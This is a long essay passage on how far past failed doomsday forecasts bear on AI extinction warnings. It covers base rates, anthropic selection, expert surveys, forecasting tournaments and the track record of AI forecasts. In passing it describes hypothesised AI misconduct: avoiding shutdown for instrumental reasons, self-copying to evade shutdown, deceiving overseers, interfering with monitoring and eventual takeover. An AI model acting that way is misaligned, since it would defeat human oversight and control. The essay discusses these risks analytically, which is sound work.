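The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn a record like this into a probability. Suppose that a forecaster knows nothing about how often a type of warning is right, so she treats every rate r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If she then sees n warnings and all of them fail, the chance of that at a given rate is (1 − r)ⁿ. Her estimate for the next warning is the average of r, weighted by those chances:

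∫ r (1 − r)ⁿ dr ÷ ∫ (1 − r)ⁿ dr = 1 / (n + 2)

If s of the n past warnings were sound, the same reasoning gives a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) that the next one is sound. After 48 failures and no successes, that probability is 1 in 50, or 2%.

This looks like a respectable version of the critics' argument, and unlike a base rate of zero, it allows for surprise. But its assumptions don't hold here. The rule treats the 48 forecasts as independent trials. If repetition means that they amount to only 10 independent ones, the estimate rises to 1 in 12, or about 8%. With no record at all, the rule also gives the first forecast of an apocalypse an even chance of being right, which is unreasonable.

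Adding sound warnings has a larger effect. The table shows how the estimate changes with what goes into the count.

| What goes into the count | Failed or false | Sound | Estimate for the next warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rode and Fischbeck's expired forecasts | 48 | 0 | 2% |
| The same, with the ozone warning | 48 | 1 | 4% |
| The same, with five sound warnings | 48 | 5 | 11% |
| Dated public forecasts by credentialed authors | 5 | 1 | 25% |
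| Rode and Fischbeck's, with Hansen and Tickner's settled cases | 52 | 28 | 35% |
| Mazur's warnings | 13 | 18 | 58% |

Adding one sound warning to the count doubles the critics' estimate, and adding five raises it more than fivefold. The fourth row counts the five clear failures by credentialed authors (Ehrlich, Gribbin and Plagemann, Browning, Watt and William Paddock) and one success, the geologists' warning about Mount St Helens. The 25% in that row is not very reliable, because critics have spent decades collecting failures of this kind and hardly anybody has collected successes. The row leaves out the ozone warning because Molina and Rowland gave no date that has passed.

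None of the rows gives a base rate for AI catastrophe. Most of the sound warnings in the lower rows were about harms already under way, such as acid rain and polluted air, while the failed ones were mostly about sudden collapse. A warning that AI may kill everyone is much closer in scale to the first row than to the last. But many people with no training in any science made forecasts counted in the first row, and Mazur's best-performing group consisted of researchers reporting their own work. The table does show that a quoted chance of 2% or 58% depends mainly on what someone chose to count.

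### Extinction forecasts and the people who survive them

If a forecast of human extinction had ever been right, no one would be left to record it. Survivors will therefore find only failed extinction forecasts in their history, however good or bad the forecasts were. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this selection effect to natural disasters in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. They pointed out that a long safe past may be a poor guide to the danger, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so far.

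Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, illustrates the effect with a simple model. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe, such as a great asteroid impact, happens in some period, and Q the chance that humanity comes through it. Among the worlds that still have people in them, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Suppose a catastrophe had a one in two chance of happening and, if it happened, a one in ten chance of leaving survivors. Only 1 in 11 inhabited worlds would then have it in their records, so a historian who trusted the records would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. If nobody can survive the catastrophe, no inhabited world has any record of it.

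The same reasoning applies to forecasts. Let r be the chance that a forecast of extinction is right, and suppose that the dates of n independent forecasts have passed. Write F for the record of n failures and S for the fact that people are still here. Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise a probability on new evidence, gives

P(r | F and S) ∝ P(F | S and r) × P(S | r) × P(r)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is whatever the reader believed about r beforehand. The first term on the right is 1 whatever r is, because if people are still here, every one of the n forecasts must have failed. The list of failures therefore adds nothing to the fact of survival.

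The result depends on the middle term, the chance of surviving if the rate is r. Leaving aside extinctions that nobody forecast, this chance is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is smaller when the forecasts are better. Someone who fully accepts the selection effect sets the term to 1 instead, because anybody who asks the question must have survived. Her beliefs about r therefore stay the same whether 10 forecasts have failed or 10,000. On this view, the critics' long list of failed extinction forecasts is worthless as evidence.

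### Is survival evidence?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that this is a mistake. He thinks a person's beliefs should depend on the evidence she has, even if she couldn't easily have had different evidence. He imagines two scholars who study the same volcanoes. Jack lives on Earth, where a big enough eruption would have prevented his birth. Jill lives on Mars, which no eruption on Earth can affect. Both know the full history of eruptions on Earth, and that none has wiped out life. Jill can obviously treat that long survival as a sign that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack has the same information, so Thomas argues that he should reach the same conclusion.

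Thomas accepts Ćirković's arithmetic. He agrees that, given our survival, the records probably contain fewer eruptions than we would expect from the true rate. But he argues that those who warn of this selection effect leave out the fact that long survival is also evidence of a low true rate. The two effects cancel exactly, so the frequency in the records is a fair estimate of the true rate.

The dispute is over how the survivors were sampled. Thomas imagines a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he went looking for centenarians and would have found some anyway. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a lot. Believers in the selection effect think humanity resembles the first group, while Thomas thinks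 Jack's case can resemble the second.

A thought experiment with two six-chamber revolvers supports Thomas. One holds one bullet and the other holds five. A prisoner picks one at random, has to fire it at himself, and lives. He must now spin the cylinder and fire again, with either gun. Because he survived, there is a five in six chance that he holds the safer gun, so he should keep it. He then has a 72% chance of surviving the second shot, compared with 28% if he switches. His survival is evidence about which gun he holds, even though he could never have observed his own death.

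The selection effect can still hold despite this, but only with extra assumptions. If the universe has a vast number of inhabited planets, some will survive however dangerous planets are. People who reason as if their planet were a random draw from those that have lasted as long will then learn nothing about the danger from its survival. Thomas himself grants that theorists disagree about how to reason in such cases. Still, a conclusion that depends on counting unseen observers on other planets is a weak basis for discarding evidence from our own, and the ordinary view that our survival is evidence about the danger looks better.

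Even if survival counts as evidence against extinction forecasts, it is too weak to give the critics much support. Suppose that ten scientists had each forecast extinction by a stated date, and that each forecast independently had a 10% chance of being right. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so ten failures would give little reason to conclude that such forecasts were worthless. It would take 29 failures in a row for the chance to fall below 5%, or 299 if each forecast had only a 1% chance of being right.

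The same calculation shows how far a long record should move her. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that extinction forecasts are right 10% of the time and that they are never right. After ten independent failures, she should give the 10% idea a chance of about 26%, and after 48, less than 1%. If she starts out undecided between 1% and never, 48 failures only lower the chance of the 1% idea from 50% to 38%. A long run of failures is therefore good evidence against a forecaster who is sure of doom, but weak evidence against one who puts the chance at 1%. Hinton's 10% to 20% for AI lies in between, and credentialed authors have made far fewer than 48 dated, independent forecasts of human extinction. Most of the forecasts that Rode and Fischbeck collected were about the collapse of the climate or of civilization, which some people would survive.

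Other critics start from an even lower figure. *red teaming existential risk from ai*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that any estimate of the danger from technology should start there. Under Bayes' rule, though, no evidence can raise a starting probability of exactly zero, because zero times anything is zero. Someone who took the advice literally would still give extinction no chance after a virus had killed nine people in ten. A very small starting probability avoids this problem, but we can't determine from the record of human survival how small it should be for a technology that didn't exist during most of that record.

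### Why this does not excuse Ehrlich or Gribbin

The selection effect can excuse only forecasts that would have left nobody to check them. Ehrlich forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in a world of 3.5 billion. Had he been right, about three billion people would have survived, along with census offices and newspapers to record the famine, so it is missing from the record because it didn't happen. Counting the chance that the reader would have been among the dead changes almost nothing. Ehrlich's worst case for the poor countries was half a billion deaths, or about one person in seven. If such a famine was as likely as not, then by Ćirković's formula 46% of survivors would have one in their past, instead of 50%.

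The excuse is weaker still for *The Jupiter Effect*. Seismographs around the world would have recorded an earthquake that destroyed Los Angeles, and Gribbin and Plagemann would have become famous for predicting it. People could have seen either forecast come true, so both count fully as failures.

The failed overpopulation forecasts are poor evidence about extinction because, as Alexander notes, they never predicted that everyone would die. Ehrlich's failure is a good reason to doubt the next biologist who gives a date for a famine. He came closest to forecasting the end of humanity in 1970, when he told CBS that the end would come within 15 years. If humanity's survival is ordinary evidence, that failure counts too, but it is one man's forecast, and he never attached a probability to it.

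## Are the people warning about AI better placed to judge?

Since past warnings give no usable base rate for AI, a lay reader has to judge the people warning about it. Goldman's tests for choosing between experts would have raised doubts about Ehrlich and more serious doubts about Gribbin and Plagemann. The best-known people warning about AI do better on some of these tests but not all.

### Training in the subject

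Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are warning about technology they helped to invent. In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues popularized backpropagation, a way of calculating how to change each setting in a neural network to reduce its errors. AI companies still use it to train their models. Today's chatbots build on Bengio's 2003 work on predicting the next word with a neural network. Paul Christiano, who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, was lead author of a 2017 paper on training AI with people's judgements of its behaviour, a method that chatbot makers adopted. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

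All three have the research training to discuss what a neural network might learn to do, whereas Ehrlich had no training in wheat. But the catastrophe they fear involves more than neural networks. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to give a superhuman AI the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with other goals could overpower humanity, and what people would do before such a machine existed. Hinton's training helps mainly with the first question. The second depends on biology, weapons and computer security, and the third is mostly a matter of politics. Hinton's warning is therefore partly a forecast outside his field, as Ehrlich's was. Ehrlich, however, could have asked an agronomist, but no discipline studies machines that overpower their makers, because there have been none.

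Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree, so his credentials are weaker than Ehrlich's. The larger problem is how he has handled evidence. Collier, who also worries about superintelligent AI, reviews his 2025 book with Nate Soares in *More Was Possible*. She recounts that he set up his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence, changed his mind about the danger, and had worked out his main argument by 2008. At that time he expected programmers to write an AI by hand, and he was sceptical of neural networks for years afterwards, which he has admitted was a mistake. In 2006 he thought an AI's values would warp as it rewrote itself. Now he also argues that they will be strange because engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them. Collier objects that his conclusion hasn't changed at all, even though the technology has changed completely.

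Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their argument applies to any superintelligence, however people build it. That position is consistent, but it means that the many facts about present systems in their book do little to support the argument.

He is also far more certain than the specialists. According to Kraus, he once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Suppose that somebody does build a superintelligence, and that everyone dies only if all three of Kraus's questions have the bad answer. If each bad answer independently has a 50% chance, the chance that everyone dies is 12.5%, which is within Hinton's range of 10% to 20%. To reach 99.5%, someone would have to be about 99.8% sure of each bad answer.

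Many of Yudkowsky's allies would reject this calculation because they think many things must go right for humanity to survive. If survival needed three separate successes, each with even odds, the chance of catastrophe would be 7 in 8. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether it is catastrophe or survival that requires several things to happen, and the arithmetic can't settle that.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

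In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement showed that some of the field's leaders were worried, but it gave no probability or date, and its signers were self-selected.

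AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has put the question to many more people. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied, according to its *FAQ*. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5%. A minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Estimates ranged from effectively zero to near certainty.

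Other randomly chosen respondents got slightly different questions. Their median answer was again 5% when the question was about extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, but 10% when it was about the same outcome through a failure to control AI. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause that outcome, and one way can't be more likely than all of them combined. Since a change of wording doubled the median, 5% shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

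The 85% who did not reply are a more obvious worry, since people who already fear AI may be more likely to answer. This kind of self-selection can matter a lot. At a public Harvard event on AI and extinction, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5% before the talks began. AI Impacts tried to avoid this bias by paying respondents and leaving risk out of the invitation. It also found the same median of 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have replied out of fear.

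This check answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the median less informative. If researchers who can barely remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, many of the answers are probably quick guesses. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, doesn't claim that the answers are reliable forecasts. She thinks they matter because people used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried. The survey disproves that, because roughly 1,400 published researchers put the danger at 5% or more, whatever the 17,000 who didn't respond think.

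Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the survey, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objected that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction, and that some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outdo people at every task. That assumption was more contentious in 2023 than it is now.

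A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?", a question that doesn't suggest any particular danger (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). Only 3% named existential risk (Intelligibberish, *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse*, 2026). That headline overstates the finding, because a researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry most about the misinformation that AI produces today. The response rate was also low, at 4%. Still, the result shows that few researchers think first of extinction when nobody has mentioned it.

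Many AI researchers may not know the argument for catastrophe. Intelligibberish cites a smaller survey by Severin Field, in which 78% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This idea, which is central to the argument, is that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Surveys of AI researchers therefore partly reflect the views of people who haven't studied the question.

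Newer surveys show more alarm. In the 2024 survey that Scott Alexander cites, the median was at least 10%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in another survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, though someone who thinks disaster quite unlikely could also support that policy.

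As in 1968, general worry does not mean agreement with the most alarming forecast. The surveys show that it is common for AI researchers to see a serious chance of catastrophe, but uncommon for them to think it nearly certain.

### The dissenters

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate of the risk from AI as below 0.01%, Bengio's as 20% and Christiano's as 46%. These figures don't all measure the same thing. When Christiano gave 46% in 2023, he meant the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%.

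LeCun has given two main reasons for his confidence. The first is that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers need not build it into machines. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek control as a means to a harmless-sounding goal, without wanting power for its own sake. The second reason is that language models learn from text and so don't understand the physical world, which he thinks keeps them well short of human intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a different kind of system. His second reason is less reassuring now that language models are solving famous problems in mathematics.

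Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who think extinction by AI has no reference class, compare AI to electricity in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them around it. They think that a system's abilities matter less than the power people give it, and that companies are slow to hand over dangerous work to machines they can't trust. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also think that confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

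Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the people who deploy AI being cautious. That is plausible for hospitals and power stations, but AI companies have less reason to be cautious in their own research, because delay helps their rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor made some concessions in November 2025, when they published a list of points of agreement with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both groups agreed that an AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. They still disagree about how likely it is to arrive soon.

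University researchers have their own reason for restraint. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains that the field earned a bad reputation by overpromising before the "AI winters", when interest and funding collapsed, and then learned to avoid talking about the future. The author now finds it very hard to get colleagues to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. Some reply that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, yet they seem to live as before.

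### Specialists against trained forecasters

Specialists may be too close to their subject to judge it. To test this, the Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests on world events. Its 2022 tournament had 169 participants. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.1%.

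The specialists weren't a neutral sample. About 42% of those in the tournament had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a threat to humanity.

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute chose 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI and had them argue for eight weeks. Its report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes eleven worried specialists and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Staff of the project's funder and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the worried group. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics at 0.1%. By the end the figures were 20% and 0.12%,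 still a more than 160-fold difference.

The two sides could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming doesn't explain it either, since the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, such as an outside tester finding that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

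The remaining disagreement came largely from different starting points. The sceptics tended to start from the base rate that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The institute didn't measure how much of the gap this caused. It was probably a large part, because the other explanations account for so little, but the groups also disagreed about how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

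The worried group also used history, starting from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. The dispute was therefore partly over which reference class AI belongs to, and critics who list failed forecasts face the same difficulty.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The sceptics' median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave a 40% chance.

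One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it was strong evidence against the worried side that the sceptics, who were clever people with good records, had heard the argument at length and not changed their minds. This has some force, since a forecaster who assumed slow change in 1968 would have been more accurate than Ehrlich. But superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about the next few months or years, and assuming slow change led them to underestimate AI progress even more than specialists did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on extinction.

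Superforecasters have since moved towards the experts on what AI can do. The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of both groups. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows that in spring 2026 both expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier, and that the superforecasters had moved about twice as far. The next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, found the superforecasters slightly more worried than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with the experts' 62%.

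The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030. The estimate rose to 10% if AI could by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

### Interests

In July 2026, staff at companies building AI published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures. The signers, who include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, warned that progress might outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, arguing that competition keeps any company from slowing down alone. They did not ask for a pause itself. Fortune (2026) describes their central worry as AI systems that design their own successors while pursuing goals their developers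 didn't intend.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that he called for a global slowdown and independent auditors, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed that the pace should be slower. In a second essay in November, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposed laws requiring outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules that protect them from competitors.

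The charge has some merit. A leading company gives up little if everyone slows down together, and small rivals find audits harder to afford. People who sign a letter asking for tools risk even less, since they keep their jobs and shares. This doesn't show that those giving warnings are insincere, but a warning is better evidence when the speaker risks or gives up something to make it. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI money. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before writing that the fears there were "not a marketing stunt", and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes him as adding that executives tone down their wording for the press.

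Some of the best-known sceptics have at least as much to lose from a slowdown as the people warning about AI. LeCun, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run AI companies. Andrew Ng, who compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, runs a fund that starts AI companies. Jensen Huang, another critic of the warnings, heads Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI runs on. Governments have interests too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Trump administration sees slowing down as a threat in itself, because it expects China to keep going.

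Financial interests are a reason to discount some people's views, but they don't settle the question. Without everyone who has a large financial stake, Hinton and Bengio are still on one side and Narayanan and Kapoor on the other.

### Comparison with Ehrlich and with Gribbin and Plagemann

| Feature | Ehrlich | Gribbin and Plagemann | Hinton, Bengio and Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
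| Research training | Butterflies | Astronomy | Computer science and neural networks | None |
| Form of the warning | Hundreds of millions dead in the 1970s | A great earthquake about 1982 | Mostly odds of 10% or more | Near certainty, no date |
| Specialists' view | Divided | Against | Divided, but many see a serious chance | Few share his certainty |
| Past cases to check | Earlier harvests and famines | Earlier gatherings of the planets | No close match | No close match |
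| Interests | Ran a campaign group | Publisher wanted a sensation | Little money at stake for Hinton or Bengio | Founded an institute that campaigns on AI |

Hinton, Bengio and Christiano differ most clearly from Ehrlich in their training. Their training is a smaller advantage than it seems, because the weakest step in *The Jupiter Effect*, the claim that planets affect sunspots, was in its authors' own subject. Other specialists exposed the mistake within about a year. Specialists have been criticizing AI warnings for much longer. They have shown that some versions are overconfident, but they haven't found a comparable error, which would refute the argument.

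The critics have a stronger case about the later steps of the argument. Like Ehrlich, AI researchers reason from a trend they understand to its effect on a whole society, which they understand less well. Their probabilities also rest on judgement, as Hinton admits. Ehrlich's famine forecast was wrong even though it had more data behind it than any estimate of extinction by AI.

Hinton's warning claims less certainty than Ehrlich's prologue. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%, so he expects it not to happen and is asking people to prepare in case it does. Yudkowsky is much closer to Ehrlich, both in his certainty and in how he treats opponents. Ehrlich dismissed optimists as irresponsible, and Yudkowsky and Soares say researchers who hope to make superintelligence safe are like alchemists who claimed to know how to turn lead into gold.

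They also differ in how they changed their minds. Ehrlich postponed the date of his predicted famine when it failed to come, and Gribbin withdrew his theory after solar activity peaked too early to fit it. Hinton became more alarmed after seeing what the new language models could do. Until about 2023 he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He told *The New York Times* that a part of him now regretted his life's work.

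## What have AI warnings forecast that can already be checked?

Barnett and colleagues object that warnings like Yudkowsky's can't be tested, because a forecast that AI will kill everyone can't be checked before the event. But people who expect a catastrophe usually expect it to come in stages. They think AI systems will improve faster than most people expect, partly by helping to build their successors, and that some will deceive the people they work for or interfere with monitoring. Eventually, they think, one will become too powerful for anybody to stop. Researchers can already look for every stage before that last one.

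When an early stage of a forecast comes true, how much a reader's estimate of catastrophe rises depends on how much she doubted that stage beforehand. Suppose she gives a 20% chance that AI will soon match people at everything, a 20% chance that such a system would turn against its makers, and a 50% chance that it would win. Her estimate of catastrophe is 2%. If AI then does match people at everything, her estimate rises to 10%. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project would hardly change their estimates, because they already expected very capable AI and doubted only the later stages.

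A correct forecast supports a theory only against rival theories that forecast something else. Accurate forecasts of AI progress therefore count against people who said AI would stall, but not against Barnett and colleagues, who are trying to build more capable AI themselves.

### Warnings that failed

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the clearest failed forecast. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20, he argued that nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom, would arrive suddenly, "no later than 2010", and would probably destroy humanity. Nobody has built such machines. In 2001 he expected his institute's AI to surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it did not.

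Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast does not belong on the same list as Ehrlich's, because Yudkowsky had no research degree or scientific post. His youth is also a fair excuse. But the forecast is still some evidence about his judgement, because he argued then, much as he does now, that a technology would cross a threshold, change everything at once and kill people by default. He now avoids giving dates, which protects him from another failure of this kind but gives readers less to judge him by.

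Other alarms concerned particular AI models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write passable paragraphs, but held back the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that it was too dangerous to release. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse and released the full version that November. It did no noticeable harm, so the alarm was false, but it was about misinformation rather than extinction.

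In 2023 the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. It argued that such a model might threaten humanity if it were seriously misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers did not intend. Meta had already released a model above that limit for anyone to download, and such models soon became common. Setting a limit that low makes it easier for people to dismiss the next one, although a proposed limit is not a forecast.

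Confident forecasts of what AI would achieve have failed too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five as settled by August, four of them wrong. Three of those four came from the heads of AI companies: Dario Amodei on how much code AI would write, Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year. The ledger covers the most prominent predictions, so its one-in-five success rate can't be applied to AI forecasts in general.

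The fourth forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within about five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. Much like Ehrlich on famine, Hinton was forecasting outside his field. He understood image recognition as well as anyone, but he was no expert on what else radiologists do or how slowly hospitals change.

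### Forecasts that were too slow

Most forecasts of AI progress have instead been too low. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists and superforecasters forecast the test scores that AI would reach within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked what probabilities they had given to the actual results.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
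|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These results are a reason to trust the specialists more than the superforecasters about AI progress, but not overwhelmingly more. The specialists assigned each of the first three scores between 2.2 and 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the scores were independent, together they would favour the specialists by about 17 to 1. But one advance in language models produced all three, so the ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1. The two groups did equally well over all 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, many of them not about AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing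 Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

For a while, forecasters caught up with AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which people predicted the best AI scores on several tests at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For simple tasks on a computer, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, the forecast was 88% and the result was about 81%.

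AI progress exceeded forecasts again in 2026. Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher figure than most forecasters gave, but it had solved 94% by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. The largest miss was about the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought AI would not solve something like one of these problems until about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

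Todd found that the heads of AI companies were the main group to predict progress too early, and only by a little. What they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. Piper (2025), in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, thinks people who dislike AI predict it badly because they tend to assume it must be incompetent or useless.

Forecasters did better on AI's effects. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large change in economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. As with Hinton's radiologists, AI improved quickly while the institutions around it changed slowly. This slightly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people will be slow to hand over power to AI.

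### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the easiest of the warnings to score because it contains many dated numbers, and its stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Daniel Kokotajlo had tried this before, in a 2021 blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who is not a neutral judge because he co-wrote the new scenario, writes that someone who missed the date on the 2021 post could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. Kokotajlo also expected in that post that AI would make propaganda far more powerful, but according to the blog Second Thoughts, one of the *AI 2027* team has acknowledged that such propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

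*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario over its first nine months, for each number forecast. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged progress to be at about 65% of the forecast pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and Todd put it at between 70% and 90% in October.

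Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. The team itself estimated that "uplift", how much AI speeds up AI research, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One team member replied that the companies' revenue had since exceeded the forecast. That answers the objection about real-world value but not the one about uplift, which matters more because the scenario's explosive growth depends on it.

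The team has also changed its dates several times. It moved them later during 2025, and when a sceptic disputed the scenario in the LessWrong post *My AI predictions for 2027*, someone replied that the whole team agreed the timeline was longer than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier still in August.

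| Date of estimate | What the team expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI most likely in 2027, with medians from 2028 to 2032 |
| February 2026 | At the pace so far, a leap from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Little change |
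| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers likely in 2027 |

These revisions compare well with Ehrlich's, which only moved the famine later. They also mean that what the team predicted depends on the date of the forecast.

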